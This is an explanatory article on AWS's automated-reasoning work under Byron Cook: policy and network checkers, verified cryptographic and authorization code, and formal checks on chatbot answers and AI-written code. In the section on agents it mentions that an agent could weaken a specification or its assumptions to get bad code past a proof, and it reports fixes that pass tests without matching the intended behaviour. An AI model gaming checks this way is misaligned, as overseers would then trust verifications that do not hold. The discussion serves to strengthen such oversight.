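# Byron Cook, AWS provable security and his case for machine-checked AI

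## Turning questions about cloud permissions and networks into logic, 2014–2019

Byron Cook is a computer scientist who became known for automatically proving that programs eventually finish. He joined Amazon in 2014 to apply mathematical proof to the security of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Citing AWS's record as evidence, he now argues that the same methods can give machine-checkable guarantees about chatbot answers, AI-written code and AI agents.

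The oldest parts of that record include two tools that check customers' settings, Zelkova for permissions and Tiros for networks. AWS rents out storage, computing power and networks over the internet, and each customer decides who can reach what. Dow Jones and Verizon both exposed customer accounts through mistakes in such settings. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers point out in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2026) that the systems in these incidents behaved as configured, but the configuration differed from what the administrators believed they had written. *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a 2026 retrospective from Amazon Science, traces Amazon's present checks on AI-generated content back to this early work on policies and networks.

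In an interview that AWS published, Cook said his best-known work before Amazon was probably Terminator, a tool for proving that programs eventually halt. No algorithm can decide whether every program halts, but Terminator could do so for many programs by improving its guess at a proof after each failed attempt. Cook and his colleagues used it to find bugs in device drivers that could make a computer unresponsive. At Amazon he founded the Automated Reasoning Group, which launched in 2016. Automated reasoning uses algorithms to search for and check proofs in mathematical logic.

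A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from the assumptions or from earlier steps. It covers every case, including those nobody has tested. Cook illustrates this with Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which holds for all right-angled triangles. Before proving anything about a system, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the system must or must not do. "Outsiders cannot read the exam answers" becomes a specification only once someone has defined "outsiders" and "read".

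AWS then uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for much of the work. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5", a solver returns x = 4. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 4", it reports that no such number exists. A tool is sound if everything it reports as proved follows from the rules and assumptions it was given. Even with a sound tool, the assumptions may be false, or the specification may not be the one its author needed.

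AWS uses the name "provable security" for its program of proving stated security properties of its own systems and of customers' settings. Cryptographers had long used the phrase for something else, usually a proof that anyone who can break a given encryption scheme can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard.

### Zelkova and the search for a forbidden request

An access policy is a set of rules that specify who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), by Backes, Bolignano, Cook and colleagues, describes how Zelkova analyses such policies. Each rule in the AWS policy language either allows or denies requests. A request succeeds if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and a request that matches no rule fails.

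People get this wrong even though it is simple. In one of the paper's examples, a lecturer allows everybody to read every file in a course folder and then denies students access to the answer sheet. Anyone on the internet who is not a student can still read the answers.

Zelkova turns each policy into a formula with variables for the person or program making the request, the action, the resource, and details such as the network of origin. Each rule becomes a set of constraints on these variables. The formula is true when at least one allow rule holds and no deny rule holds, so the requests that make it true are exactly those the policy allows. Wildcards become constraints on strings ("begins with", "contains", "ends with", or a regular expression for harder patterns), and internet addresses become strings of bits.

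Zelkova's basic operation compares two policies. To show that policy A permits nothing beyond policy B, it has the solver look for a request that A allows and B denies, expressed as "A and not B". If the solver finds one, the claim is false; if it proves that none exists, the claim holds for every possible request. Backes and colleagues phrase the check equivalently as "A implies B". Policy B serves as the specification, and customers write it in the ordinary policy language, so they don't need to learn logic to state it.

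A storage bucket, the container in which Amazon's storage service S3 keeps files, makes a small example. The documentation page AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* includes a policy that lets anyone upload files, on the condition that the request comes from a network whose identifier matches "vpc-*". A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is an isolated network that a customer sets up inside AWS, so the condition looks like a restriction to private networks. Suppose the owner meant only her own, vpc-91237329. Then the two policies are:

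- A: the action is an upload, and the request has a source network whose identifier begins with "vpc-".
- B: the action is an upload, and the request has a source network whose identifier equals "vpc-91237329".

"A and not B" describes an upload from a network whose identifier begins with "vpc-" but isn't vpc-91237329. All VPC identifiers begin that way, so the solver can satisfy the formula with any other identifier, such as vpc-00000000. This means any AWS customer can create a VPC and write to this bucket. If the owner replaces the pattern with her network's exact identifier, the formula requires an identifier that both equals vpc-91237329 and differs from it. No request can satisfy that, which proves that the new policy doesn't allow uploads from other networks.

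Missing information can create the same kind of vulnerability. Backes and colleagues give an example of a message-queue policy that requires messages to come from a particular source, but only if the request names a source. Anyone can therefore post to the queue by sending a request that doesn't name one.

Before Zelkova, some customers had scripts that searched policy text for warning signs such as a bare wildcard. These scripts are unsound because they do not fully account for what the policy language means. Amazon used this difference to promote Zelkova. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), published on All Things Distributed, contrasts Zelkova's proofs with heuristics and pattern matching.

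With wildcards, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. In 2018, Zelkova ran three solvers in parallel and took whichever result came first. The solvers were Z3, CVC4 and Z3automata, an in-house extension of Z3 meant for difficult string patterns. For example, neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether some string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b", though it can be shown by hand that none does. Such cases were rare. Z3automata finished first in 525 of a million checks in which a matching request existed, and in none of a million in which no such request existed. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions within 160 milliseconds.

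Those last figures bear on an outside criticism made in a 2022 conference talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*. The speakers built a simplified Zelkova from the published paper and argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The paper gives them some support, since it reports that whenever the solvers found that no offending request existed, the contradiction lay in the simple string constraints. A simpler checker might well have settled most of these cases. But the owner of an unusual policy does not know in advance that it is unusual, and with millions of checks a day, rare patterns turn up constantly.

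Zelkova's load grew from somewhere between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day in 2018 to a billion solver queries a day in 2022. Amazon's engineers found that speed and correctness become hard to separate at that scale. They stop a solver after 30 seconds, and public-access checks treat a bucket as public if its query times out. This errs on the safe side, but a new solver version that is slower on a single query can lock people out of a bucket whose settings haven't changed. When cvc5, the successor to CVC4, timed out on queries that CVC4 could handle, the engineers ended up running both.

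The same engineers also wanted more assurance about the answer "no such request exists". A solver that finds a request can display it, and anyone can check it against the policy. A solver that finds none should produce a proof for an independent program to check, and in 2022 Amazon was still asking for solvers that could do this fast enough. So "proved" meant, for Zelkova, that a well-tested solver had reported no solution, and that AWS's translation of its policy language into logic was faithful. (AWS later replaced the engine that makes the actual access decisions with one it had proved correct.)

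### Who writes the specification

Most customers will never write a second policy to compare with their own. AWS built two features on Zelkova that use different methods to remove the need for customers to write one.

S3 Block Public Access rejects a new bucket policy if Zelkova finds that it grants public access, and since April 2023 AWS has turned it on for all new buckets. The customer supplies only the policy, so AWS had to decide what "public" means. As D'Antoni (2024) explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, the idea is to extract from the policy the entities the customer evidently trusts, such as particular accounts or networks, and call the policy public if it grants any access beyond them.

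A policy with many restrictions can still be public. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* describes a policy that admits only a user named Alice who is in the finance department, belongs to some organization, has logged in with two-factor authentication over a secure connection, and comes from the private IP address 10.20.30.40. This policy is public because an outsider can create a user named Alice in their own account and meet the other conditions. A policy can admit hundreds of thousands of users without being public if they all belong to one named organization, which the customer can identify and trust.

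AWS's cutoff for internet addresses is more arbitrary. AWS treats a policy as public if it opens a bucket to a range broader than a "/8", which contains about 16.8 million addresses, so a bucket open to an entire /8 counts as non-public. AWS chose this cutoff, and it doesn't make the solver's reasoning less sound. The feature also covers only policies attached directly to storage resources, and AWS tells customers to inspect policies attached to users and encryption keys separately.

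Zelkova was originally used to check whether a policy was acceptable, which required a security engineer to define "acceptable". IAM Access Analyzer (IAM, for identity and access management, is AWS's permission system) instead reports who has access from outside the customer's own account or organization, and the owner decides whether that was intended. To produce the list, it collects the constants in the policy, such as network names and organization numbers, and uses them to divide all possible requests into groups. Starting from the broadest group, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request there that no narrower group would cover. If so, it adds the group to the list; if not, it splits the group and repeats the check. The list covers all such access, but a finding may also include some requests that the policy denies, because Amazon left exceptions out of the findings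 to keep them readable.

### Tiros and the paths through a network

Whether an outsider can reach a machine also depends on the network around it. AWS customers build virtual networks from more than thirty kinds of component, including subnets, gateways, routing tables and firewall rules. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (2019), by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, again including Cook, describes a tool for analyzing these networks.

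Tiros analyzes a customer's network without sending traffic over it. It combines general rules about how AWS networking behaves with a snapshot of facts about that network, such as that machine 1234 is in the subnet called "web". The rules, more than 240 of them in one version, determine what follows from those facts. One rule defines when a machine can reach another through a chain of logins over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. Machine 1 can tunnel to machine 2 if it can log in to it directly, or if it can tunnel to a third machine that can tunnel to machine 2. A typical query is whether the public internet can reach any machine over SSH. If Tiros finds no such machine, the routes and firewall rules in the snapshot allow no such connection, which probing could not establish on a large network.

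The team wrote the rules three times, once for each reasoning engine. Soufflé works in Datalog, a language of facts and rules like those above, and derives everything that follows from them. MonoSAT is an SMT solver that can reason about graphs. In its version, each component is a point and each possible hop is a line between two points, which is open or closed depending on a data packet's addresses and ports. For example, a machine's link to its subnet is closed to any packet whose source address isn't the machine's own. The solver searches for both a packet and a path open to that packet. Vampire, a general theorem prover, performed so poorly on the long lists of possible values in network descriptions that the team left it out of its measurements.

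On 10,000 customer snapshots from December 2018, MonoSAT took 1.39 seconds in the median case and 2.6 at worst, against 5.1 and 45.1 for Soufflé. On artificial networks, MonoSAT could usually handle 100,000 machines, a size Soufflé never reached. But on one family of networks with a vast number of distinct paths, MonoSAT took almost an hour for 10,000 machines, while Soufflé took 81 seconds. MonoSAT also handled only reachability, so Tiros needed one of the other tools for questions about how a customer had labelled or arranged machines.

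Amazon Inspector, a security service, ran six Tiros checks on customers' networks, and AWS used the tool to produce part of the evidence for its payment-card audits. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates had AWS build a version that checks new network designs, before deployment, for paths that could leak data. Tiros now also powers Reachability Analyzer. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists what the analysis leaves out. The analysis ignores whether the machines behind a load balancer are working, for example, and does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names. A "reachable" result therefore means that the settings leave a path open, whether or not anything at the far end would respond.

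Amazon has continued to use the approach. In *Using mathematics to validate network configurations* (November 2026), DaCosta described static analysis of deployed networks that reduces the risk of sensitive data leaking between partitions.

### What people think a policy permits

Built-in checks cover common worries about policies, and Access Analyzer automatically lists outside access. But someone still has to look at the result and know whether it is what they wanted, and people are poor at reading policies. AWS therefore overstated the benefit when it introduced Zelkova to customers by writing that they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies.

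Vatsa and colleagues at Stevens Institute of Technology first measured how poorly language models read policies, then built a tool to help. Each model predicted the outcome of 20 requests per policy, ten that the policy allowed and ten that it denied, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models scored between 59% and 68%, though their explanations of the policies were fluent and consistent. The best of them, Grok 3, dates from early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

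Their tool, PolicySummarizer, uses the language model for a smaller task. The tool itself translates the policy into logic, much as Zelkova does, and derives an exact description of the files the policy makes accessible. Exact descriptions can be unreadable. The one for a musician who wants to publish a folder of songs and a folder of lyrics ran to more than 4,000 characters. The model shortens the description, and the tool then calculates what share of the file names covered by either version are covered by both. If the share falls below the user's threshold, the tool returns the exact version.

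The summaries were tested on 546 AWS policies, which earlier researchers had derived from 41 policies on user forums by making small changes. The model's short version matched the exact one perfectly in 497 cases, taking the best of five tries and counting names of up to 100 characters. In 27 cases the two had almost nothing in common, and the outcome there depends on the threshold.

A separate study tested whether summaries help people. Its 41 participants were graduate students and software engineers who rated their own experience with AWS at about 3 out of 5. They did two tasks, first from the raw policy text and then with PolicySummarizer. In one, they listed everything that an overly permissive policy exposed; 25 got it right from the text and all 41 with the tool. In the other, they compared an old policy with a rewritten one and listed which files had become accessible and which were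 no longer accessible. The two policies were equivalent, so the right answer to both parts was "none". The part about files that were no longer accessible was the hardest; 16 participants (39%) got it right from the text and 38 (93%) with the tool.

Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the same problem. Extrapolating from a different part of the study, the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the 16 to about 28. There were also only two scenarios. The 39% comes from the first attempt, so practice did not affect it. Most of these readers thought that a harmless rewrite had taken access away from someone. Zelkova could have shown that the two policies were equivalent. Had the policies differed, the 2018 version would have reported which one was more permissive, or that neither contained the other, but the readers would still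 have had to find the difference in the text.

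## Proofs of AWS's own code, and what they mean for code written by AI, 2018–2026

Zelkova's and Tiros's findings about a customer's settings hold only if AWS's software enforces those settings as the tools assume. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*The Great Security Update*), Cook recalled customers asking how they could know that AWS interpreted their policies correctly, and his group set out to prove that it did. By then, AWS had already completed proofs about parts of its encryption code.

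Programs are harder to reason about than policies because they contain loops. A solver can't try every possible number of repetitions, so a proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and stays true after each pass. For a loop that adds up a list, an invariant is "the total equals the sum of the items read so far". Once the loop has read every item, the invariant implies that the total is right. Cook said that tools can often find invariants for cryptographic code automatically, because its loops tend to be simple. Finding them for harder programs usually meant hiring someone with a PhD.

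### s2n and the distance from a standard to C code

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Amazon's open-source implementation, s2n, is written in C. Engineers at AWS and Galois, a software verification company, worked on s2n's message authentication, random-number generation, and handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection.

The method for message authentication, HMAC, attaches a short code to each message so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it. For a secret key K and a message m, a US government standard defines the code as

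HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or on bits, ‖ joins two strings, and opad and ipad are constants. The C code looks very different because messages arrive over a network in pieces, and the code has to keep a running state between pieces.

The engineers used a series of proofs to connect the C code to HMAC's security. They wrote the formula in Cryptol, Galois's specification language, along with a second version that takes the message piece by piece, and proved that both give the same result however the message is divided. They then proved that the C code matches the piecewise version. For the security of the formula itself, they reused an academic proof that nobody without the key can feasibly tell HMAC's output from random bits, given some assumptions about the hash function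 H. According to Galois's *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, this work lets people reason about three lines of Cryptol instead of 103 lines of HMAC code.

The engineers checked the link to the C code for only some message sizes, because the tool for that step unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and has to run separately for each size. TLS messages can reach 16 kilobytes. For each of six hash functions, they checked six message sizes and three key sizes, choosing sizes that would exercise every branch of the code. They acknowledged that this fell short of a full proof. They also assumed that the hash functions themselves were correct.

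For the handshake, they translated the internet standards into Cryptol by hand and proved that s2n produces only message sequences that the standards allow. They did not model the contents of the messages, and they assumed that the protocol itself was secure. The work exposed missing branches in s2n's handshake code, which Amazon fixed in 2017.

The proofs run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to s2n, and a failed proof is flagged just as a failed test is. From November 2016 until the team published its results in 2018, the proofs ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times. A developer can usually rewrite the inside of a function without touching the proof, since the proof concerns what the function computes. Changing a function's inputs is more likely to require repairing the proof by hand. The team also keeps deliberately broken versions of the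 code to confirm that the proofs fail when they should.

None of this covers how long the code takes to run. In 2016 the cryptographers Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson published a timing attack on s2n, which infers secrets from small differences in running time. The HMAC proof would not have ruled out the attack, because a function can always return the right answer and still leak information through its running time. The s2n developers check timing separately.

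AWS has also proved parts of AWS-LC, its general cryptography library. Slides from AWS (2024) list those proofs by algorithm and processor. One entry covers the ECDSA signature method with one elliptic curve and one hash function, on x86 processors with certain built-in instructions. The proofs cover only the results and memory use of the listed combinations, so AWS-LC could have a serious flaw outside their scope even if every proof is valid.

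### Replacing the authorization engine

The authorization engine decides whether each request to AWS succeeds. By 2019 its Java code was about a decade old, and engineers had become wary of changing it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, which Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues presented in May 2025, describes the four years they spent on a replacement. They judged the old code too hard to verify as it stood, so they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses SMT solvers.

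The team had to derive the specification from the old engine's code and documentation. They made it simple enough to understand and able to run as a program. Random tests against the old engine found 13 differences, which they corrected. They also proved 52 properties the specification ought to have, such as that a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

Wildcard matching shows how the specification differs from the code that runs. Under the specification, a pattern that starts with a star, which can stand for any string, matches a text if the rest of the pattern matches that text, or if the whole pattern matches the text without its first character. This definition is easy to check by eye, but running it can take exponential time. The production version steps through the pattern and the text with two counters, and its running time grows at worst with the square of the input length. Dafny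 proves that the two versions agree on every pattern and every text. The production version is 220 lines long, but 111 of those lines exist only for the proof and are removed before the program runs. The whole engine has 2,751 lines of working code and 11,570 lines of specification and proofs.

AWS then had to turn the Dafny code back into Java. The standard Dafny compiler produced slow Java that people could hardly read, so the team wrote its own compiler, which translates almost line by line. Nobody has proved this compiler correct, but the team tested it with randomly generated programs and fixed the several bugs they found. Engineers who knew the old engine could also review the Java directly.

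Throughout 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, first on 0.1% of a sample and eventually on the whole sample. The comparison exposed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates because policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. The old engine kept them, so a few decisions differed. No proof could have caught this, because the new code did what its specification required. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, and AWS switched over in early 2024.

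In the podcast, Cook qualified the word "correctness" for this result, explaining that the engine is correct with respect to the meaning of the policy language that AWS had already defined for Zelkova. If a policy exposes a bucket to the internet, a correct engine will therefore still allow that access.

In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Cook writes that the engine handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second and that the new version is 50% faster. Chakarov and colleagues report that the time per decision fell by 65% on average, a nearly threefold speedup. Cook argues that verified code often runs faster because engineers dare to optimize it, and the team optimized the engine repeatedly during the shadow runs without changing any decisions. But AWS also rewrote the whole engine, and a rewrite without proofs would probably have produced some of the speedup.

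### The Nitro Isolation Engine, and what code proofs assume

AWS's newest large proof concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers apart when they share a physical machine. The engine sits beneath the rest of AWS's hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines, and controls all access to their memory. InfoQ (2026) reported that it became generally available in June 2026. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. They establish that the code meets its specification, that one customer's operations cannot alter another's private data, and that private data cannot leak except through permitted channels. The team used Verus and other tools for the locks that coordinate simultaneous operations. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) presents Verus as an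 automatic checker for programs in the Rust language. The proof applies only to the isolation component's calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, so it is narrower than Saidi's description of Nitro, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor".

All these proofs rest on unproved assumptions. Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions for Nitro. The proof of the authorization engine depends on the team's compiler and on 1,557 lines that describe how Java's standard libraries behave and that Dafny accepts without checking. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. Kathleen Fisher, a verification researcher who appeared on the podcast with Cook, gave the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a well-known correctness proof. Its first version relied on an assumption about the part that reads the source code, which turned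 out to be false.

Engineers can weaken some assumptions. If a program calls the operating system, the proof can require the program to behave properly whatever the system returns. This is often too pessimistic and the proof fails, so the engineers add only the assumptions about the operating system that they need. They could also verify the processor, but that proof would rest on assumptions about physics. "You're only ever raising assurance," Cook said. "You're never getting 100% assurance."

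### Rerunning the proofs on code that agents change

In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook said that after ten years of proofs, Amazon can use AI coding agents with more confidence because it can apply its existing tools to whatever the agents change.

He is right about code that already has a specification. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, no matter who wrote the program. If an AI agent writes a faster wildcard matcher and Dafny proves that it agrees with the simple definition, AWS has the same assurance as if its best engineer had written the code.

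This only works if the agent can't edit the specification or the assumptions, because it could get bad code through by weakening them. New features are harder than optimizations because they need a new specification. An agent asked to speed up encryption code could also introduce a timing leak, which a proof that the code's output is correct would not catch.

A proof can also fail when it is rerun even though nothing is wrong. Cook said that renaming a variable can turn a three-second check into one that never finishes. While AWS was building the authorization engine, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team cut fragile proof steps from 41 to 4, largely by spelling out more of the reasoning for the solver. This lengthened the proofs in the module that handles text from 300 lines to 1,100. Agents that produce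 changes faster than people do would trigger more of these failures. The agents may also be able to repair the proofs, and nobody has to trust their repairs because the verifier checks them.

Most of Amazon's code has no proof to rerun. Some rules apply to every service, though, and Cook points to a company-wide analysis of data flows that enforces ones such as "credentials are never logged". Defining even these rules precisely takes work. In the podcast, he asked what counts as encryption in the rule "all data at rest is encrypted", and whether data that circulates endlessly through a network without reaching a disk is at rest.

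### Code that has no specification yet

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Amazon researchers, measured what happens when an agent has to write the specification itself. It started from 500 real problem reports in open-source Python projects, each with a human-written fix and hidden tests for judging new fixes. The study's tool, BenchProofer, adds a specification in logic and a proof that the human fix meets it. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduced the tool to a wider audience in November.

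In one case, software cut off the edges of a chart because it had computed the chart's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The specification requires that the boundaries enclose every point and that each side touch at least one. Without the second condition, a chart that was far too large would pass. BenchProofer accepts a specification only if the human fix satisfies it and the original faulty code doesn't. AI auditors then look for incorrect programs that would also satisfy it.

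Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. Working normally, it produced fixes that passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which a passing fix behaved differently from the human-written one. The share of cases with a passing fix and no such difference found was only 58.2%. The paper describes this as overturning about a quarter of the passing fixes, but 26.8 points out of 85 is nearly a third. Some of the differences may concern behavior that the problem report didn't specify. Even so, the result is evidence against accepting AI-written code because it passes the tests.

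| What the agent had | Fixes passing the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem report only | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and a specification it had to write itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verifiers. Giving the agent a correct specification helped a great deal, only partly because it revealed which code to change. Almost all the fixes that passed the tests in this setting also passed verification. Having the agent write its own specification brought essentially no improvement. When Ma and colleagues had it write specifications as a separate task, about 56% passed their audit. Faulty specifications usually described some of the affected functions accurately but ignored others, so an agent could prove that its code met the specification without solving the reported problem.

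These experiments give a weaker guarantee than the proofs at AWS. The verifiers don't work directly on the projects' code, so the proofs cover translations of it, and AI judges decide whether each translation matches the original. The auditors that graded the specifications were also language models. The study tested only one model, and newer ones may write better specifications.

The results support Cook's argument for code that already has a specification, but count against extending it to code that doesn't. Verifying s2n's HMAC code and random-number generator took about three months of engineering each, and verifying its handshake took eight. Even with an old engine that could supply the right answer to any request, the authorization team needed production traffic to find the last seven errors in its specification, and a new program written by an agent has no old version to compare with.

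AI has meanwhile made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found long-standing bugs. Claude worked on the compiled code, so these proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. Some security properties, such as never reading outside the memory set aside for the data, apply to nearly every program and don't require anyone to specify what a particular library is for.

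AWS also uses the same tools to look for bugs. In *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026), it announced that a combination of language models and automated reasoning had found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. Most appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. In Paxos, a method by which computers agree on a value, the events in a single round among three machines can happen in more than 90,000 orders, even if no messages get lost. Brooker says that the bugs can lose data or take a service offline, but that they are not the vulnerabilities attackers use to break into systems. His claim that the best AI models miss such bugs rests on AWS's experience. AWS is now offering the technique to selected customers.

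Finding 800 bugs doesn't show how many are left. A bug report needs only one sequence of events that goes wrong, and anyone can confirm it by reproducing the failure, even if the model used to find it was incomplete. Proving that no such sequence exists requires a model that includes every relevant behavior of the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made a similar point in *The proof is in the spec*, after an Anthropic engineer reported that Claude had formalized a body of code in Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes. They welcomed the fixes but argued that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, but the distinction doesn't depend on that.

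The index that locates files in S3 had a bug that the system recovered from automatically, but engineers could not find its cause for some time. According to Cook, they used a formal specification of the index to find the bug and then prove that no others of its type remained. They went from releasing improvements three or four times a year to every month or two.

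## Checking chatbot answers against written rules, 2023–2026

Early in 2023, as company boards looked for ways to use generative AI, AWS customers began asking Cook's group whether a chatbot's answers were correct, and later whether AI agents would behave correctly. On The Cognitive Revolution in December 2025, Cook said that his group could adapt many of its existing techniques. He described a policy under the US Family and Medical Leave Act, which entitles many employees to unpaid leave for illness or family care, as "very similar to an AWS policy on S3 buckets". For agents, AWS now offers Greenlight, which blocks actions that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026).

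Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An access policy consists of rules with conditions, which together give a yes-or-no answer, and AWS can prove what such a policy allows.
2. A leave policy also consists of rules with conditions that give a yes-or-no answer.
3. So AWS can prove whether a chatbot has answered a question about a leave policy correctly.

The conclusion also assumes that someone can translate the leave policy into logic without changing its meaning. This was a modest assumption for access policies, because customers write them in a formal language whose meaning AWS has fixed, Zelkova translates every policy by the same procedure, and requests to AWS arrive as structured data. But the leave policy, the employee's question and the chatbot's answer are all in English. A checker therefore has to translate both the rules and each answer from English, and nobody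 has fixed in advance what every phrase means.

### From a leave policy to a verdict

AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024 and released them in August 2025. They are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on language models. The chatbot answers freely, and the filter checks the answer afterwards. This design fits Cook's argument in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025) that hallucination is fundamental to how language models work and is even their "greatest asset", because it lets them connect distant ideas.

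*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presented the method. "Neurosymbolic" means combining neural networks with logical tools such as solvers. Cook co-authored both this paper and a revised version by An, Bayless and colleagues, which describes the commercial service in detail.

Suppose an employee handbook contains this invented rule: "Employees may take family leave if they have worked here for at least 12 months and have worked at least 1,250 hours in the past year." A language model first splits the document into passages and turns each into variables and logical rules, a step known as autoformalization. Here it might create the variables "months employed", "hours in the past year" and "may take leave", each with a description in English, and write:

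if months employed ≥ 12 and hours in the past year ≥ 1,250, then may take leave

Real documents produce far more. One of 274 pages yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Few customers can read logic, so the tool then uses a solver to generate situations that the rules permit, and the customer checks whether they look right. For this rule, one example is an employee of three months who may take leave. The formula grants leave to everyone who meets both conditions, but it doesn't deny leave to anyone else. In English, "if" often means "only if" as well. The personnel manager explains the problem in ordinary language, and the model changes the rule to "if and only if". She can also read the rules in stiff English, which the tool produces from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce errors. Cook compares this review to the way he has always worked, with a logic expert and an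 expert in the subject going through examples together until they find no more mistakes.

Once the chatbot is in use, an employee might write that she has worked at the company for two years and ask whether she can take family leave. The chatbot says yes. Three language models each translate this exchange into facts and a conclusion, in this case "months employed = 24" and "may take leave". The solver tests whether the translations agree. By default, all three must agree before the tool gives a verdict on the answer. If they don't, the application can ask the user what she meant. Cook's example is a travel chatbot that asks whether the customer means a first-class or a coach ticket.

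The solver next searches for a situation that fits the rules and the facts but makes the conclusion false. It finds one in which the employee worked 900 hours in the past year, and another in which she worked 1,400 and the conclusion is true. The answer is therefore neither proved nor refuted. The tool returns both situations to the chatbot, which can then ask for her hours or revise its answer to "Yes, provided you worked at least 1,250 hours in the past year." No situation contradicts the revised answer, so the solver proves it. If the chatbot had told someone with 900 hours that she could take leave, the solver would have refuted that answer.

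An and colleagues give an example in which this search finds something a fluent reader misses. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can buy credits worth $1 for $0.60 and use them for up to half the price, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. Can a senior with $35.40 visit in the low season?

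She can get in by accepting the smaller discount and using credits. The price before tax rises to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9, so she spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. With the full discount she would pay $35.75, which makes "no" seem like the obvious answer. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted that wrong answer with plausible explanations, while the solver found the combination that refutes it.

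### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the checks, and Cook used similar words on All Things Distributed. The technical paper reports a different quantity, which it calls soundness. In logic the word allows for no exceptions, but An and colleagues redefine it as a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The researchers tested the system on questions about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. The test included 377 correct answers and 186 that the system should not approve. They made most of these 186 by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim. Because language models' output varies from run to run, they checked every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated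 rules beforehand.

The system wrongly approved an answer 10 times, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining can raise a system's soundness score, and they also report the share of correct answers confirmed.

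The table below shows illustrative results for 10,000 answers, using a checker that confirms 15% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. These rates are close to those in the test.

| | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 1,350 of 9,000 | 750 of 5,000 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 of 1,000 | 100 of 5,000 |
| Answers not approved | 8,630 | 9,150 |
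| Soundness | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 1.5% | 11.8% |

With the weaker chatbot, nearly one in eight approvals is wrong, but the checker still scores 99%. An and colleagues chose that measure because companies running chatbots at scale want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. An employee who has just received an approved answer needs the last row instead. In the actual test, 10 of 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong.

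AWS's system had less of an advantage over language models asked to judge the answers than one might expect from the 99% figure. When three of these judgments had to agree, the models approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones, so 7.6% of their approvals were wrong. AWS's system did about as well when it used only one translation, approving 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones. Most of its lead in soundness came from requiring three translations to agree, which also made it withhold approval more often. Its other advantage is that each proof comes with the rules it used, so an auditor can inspect them.

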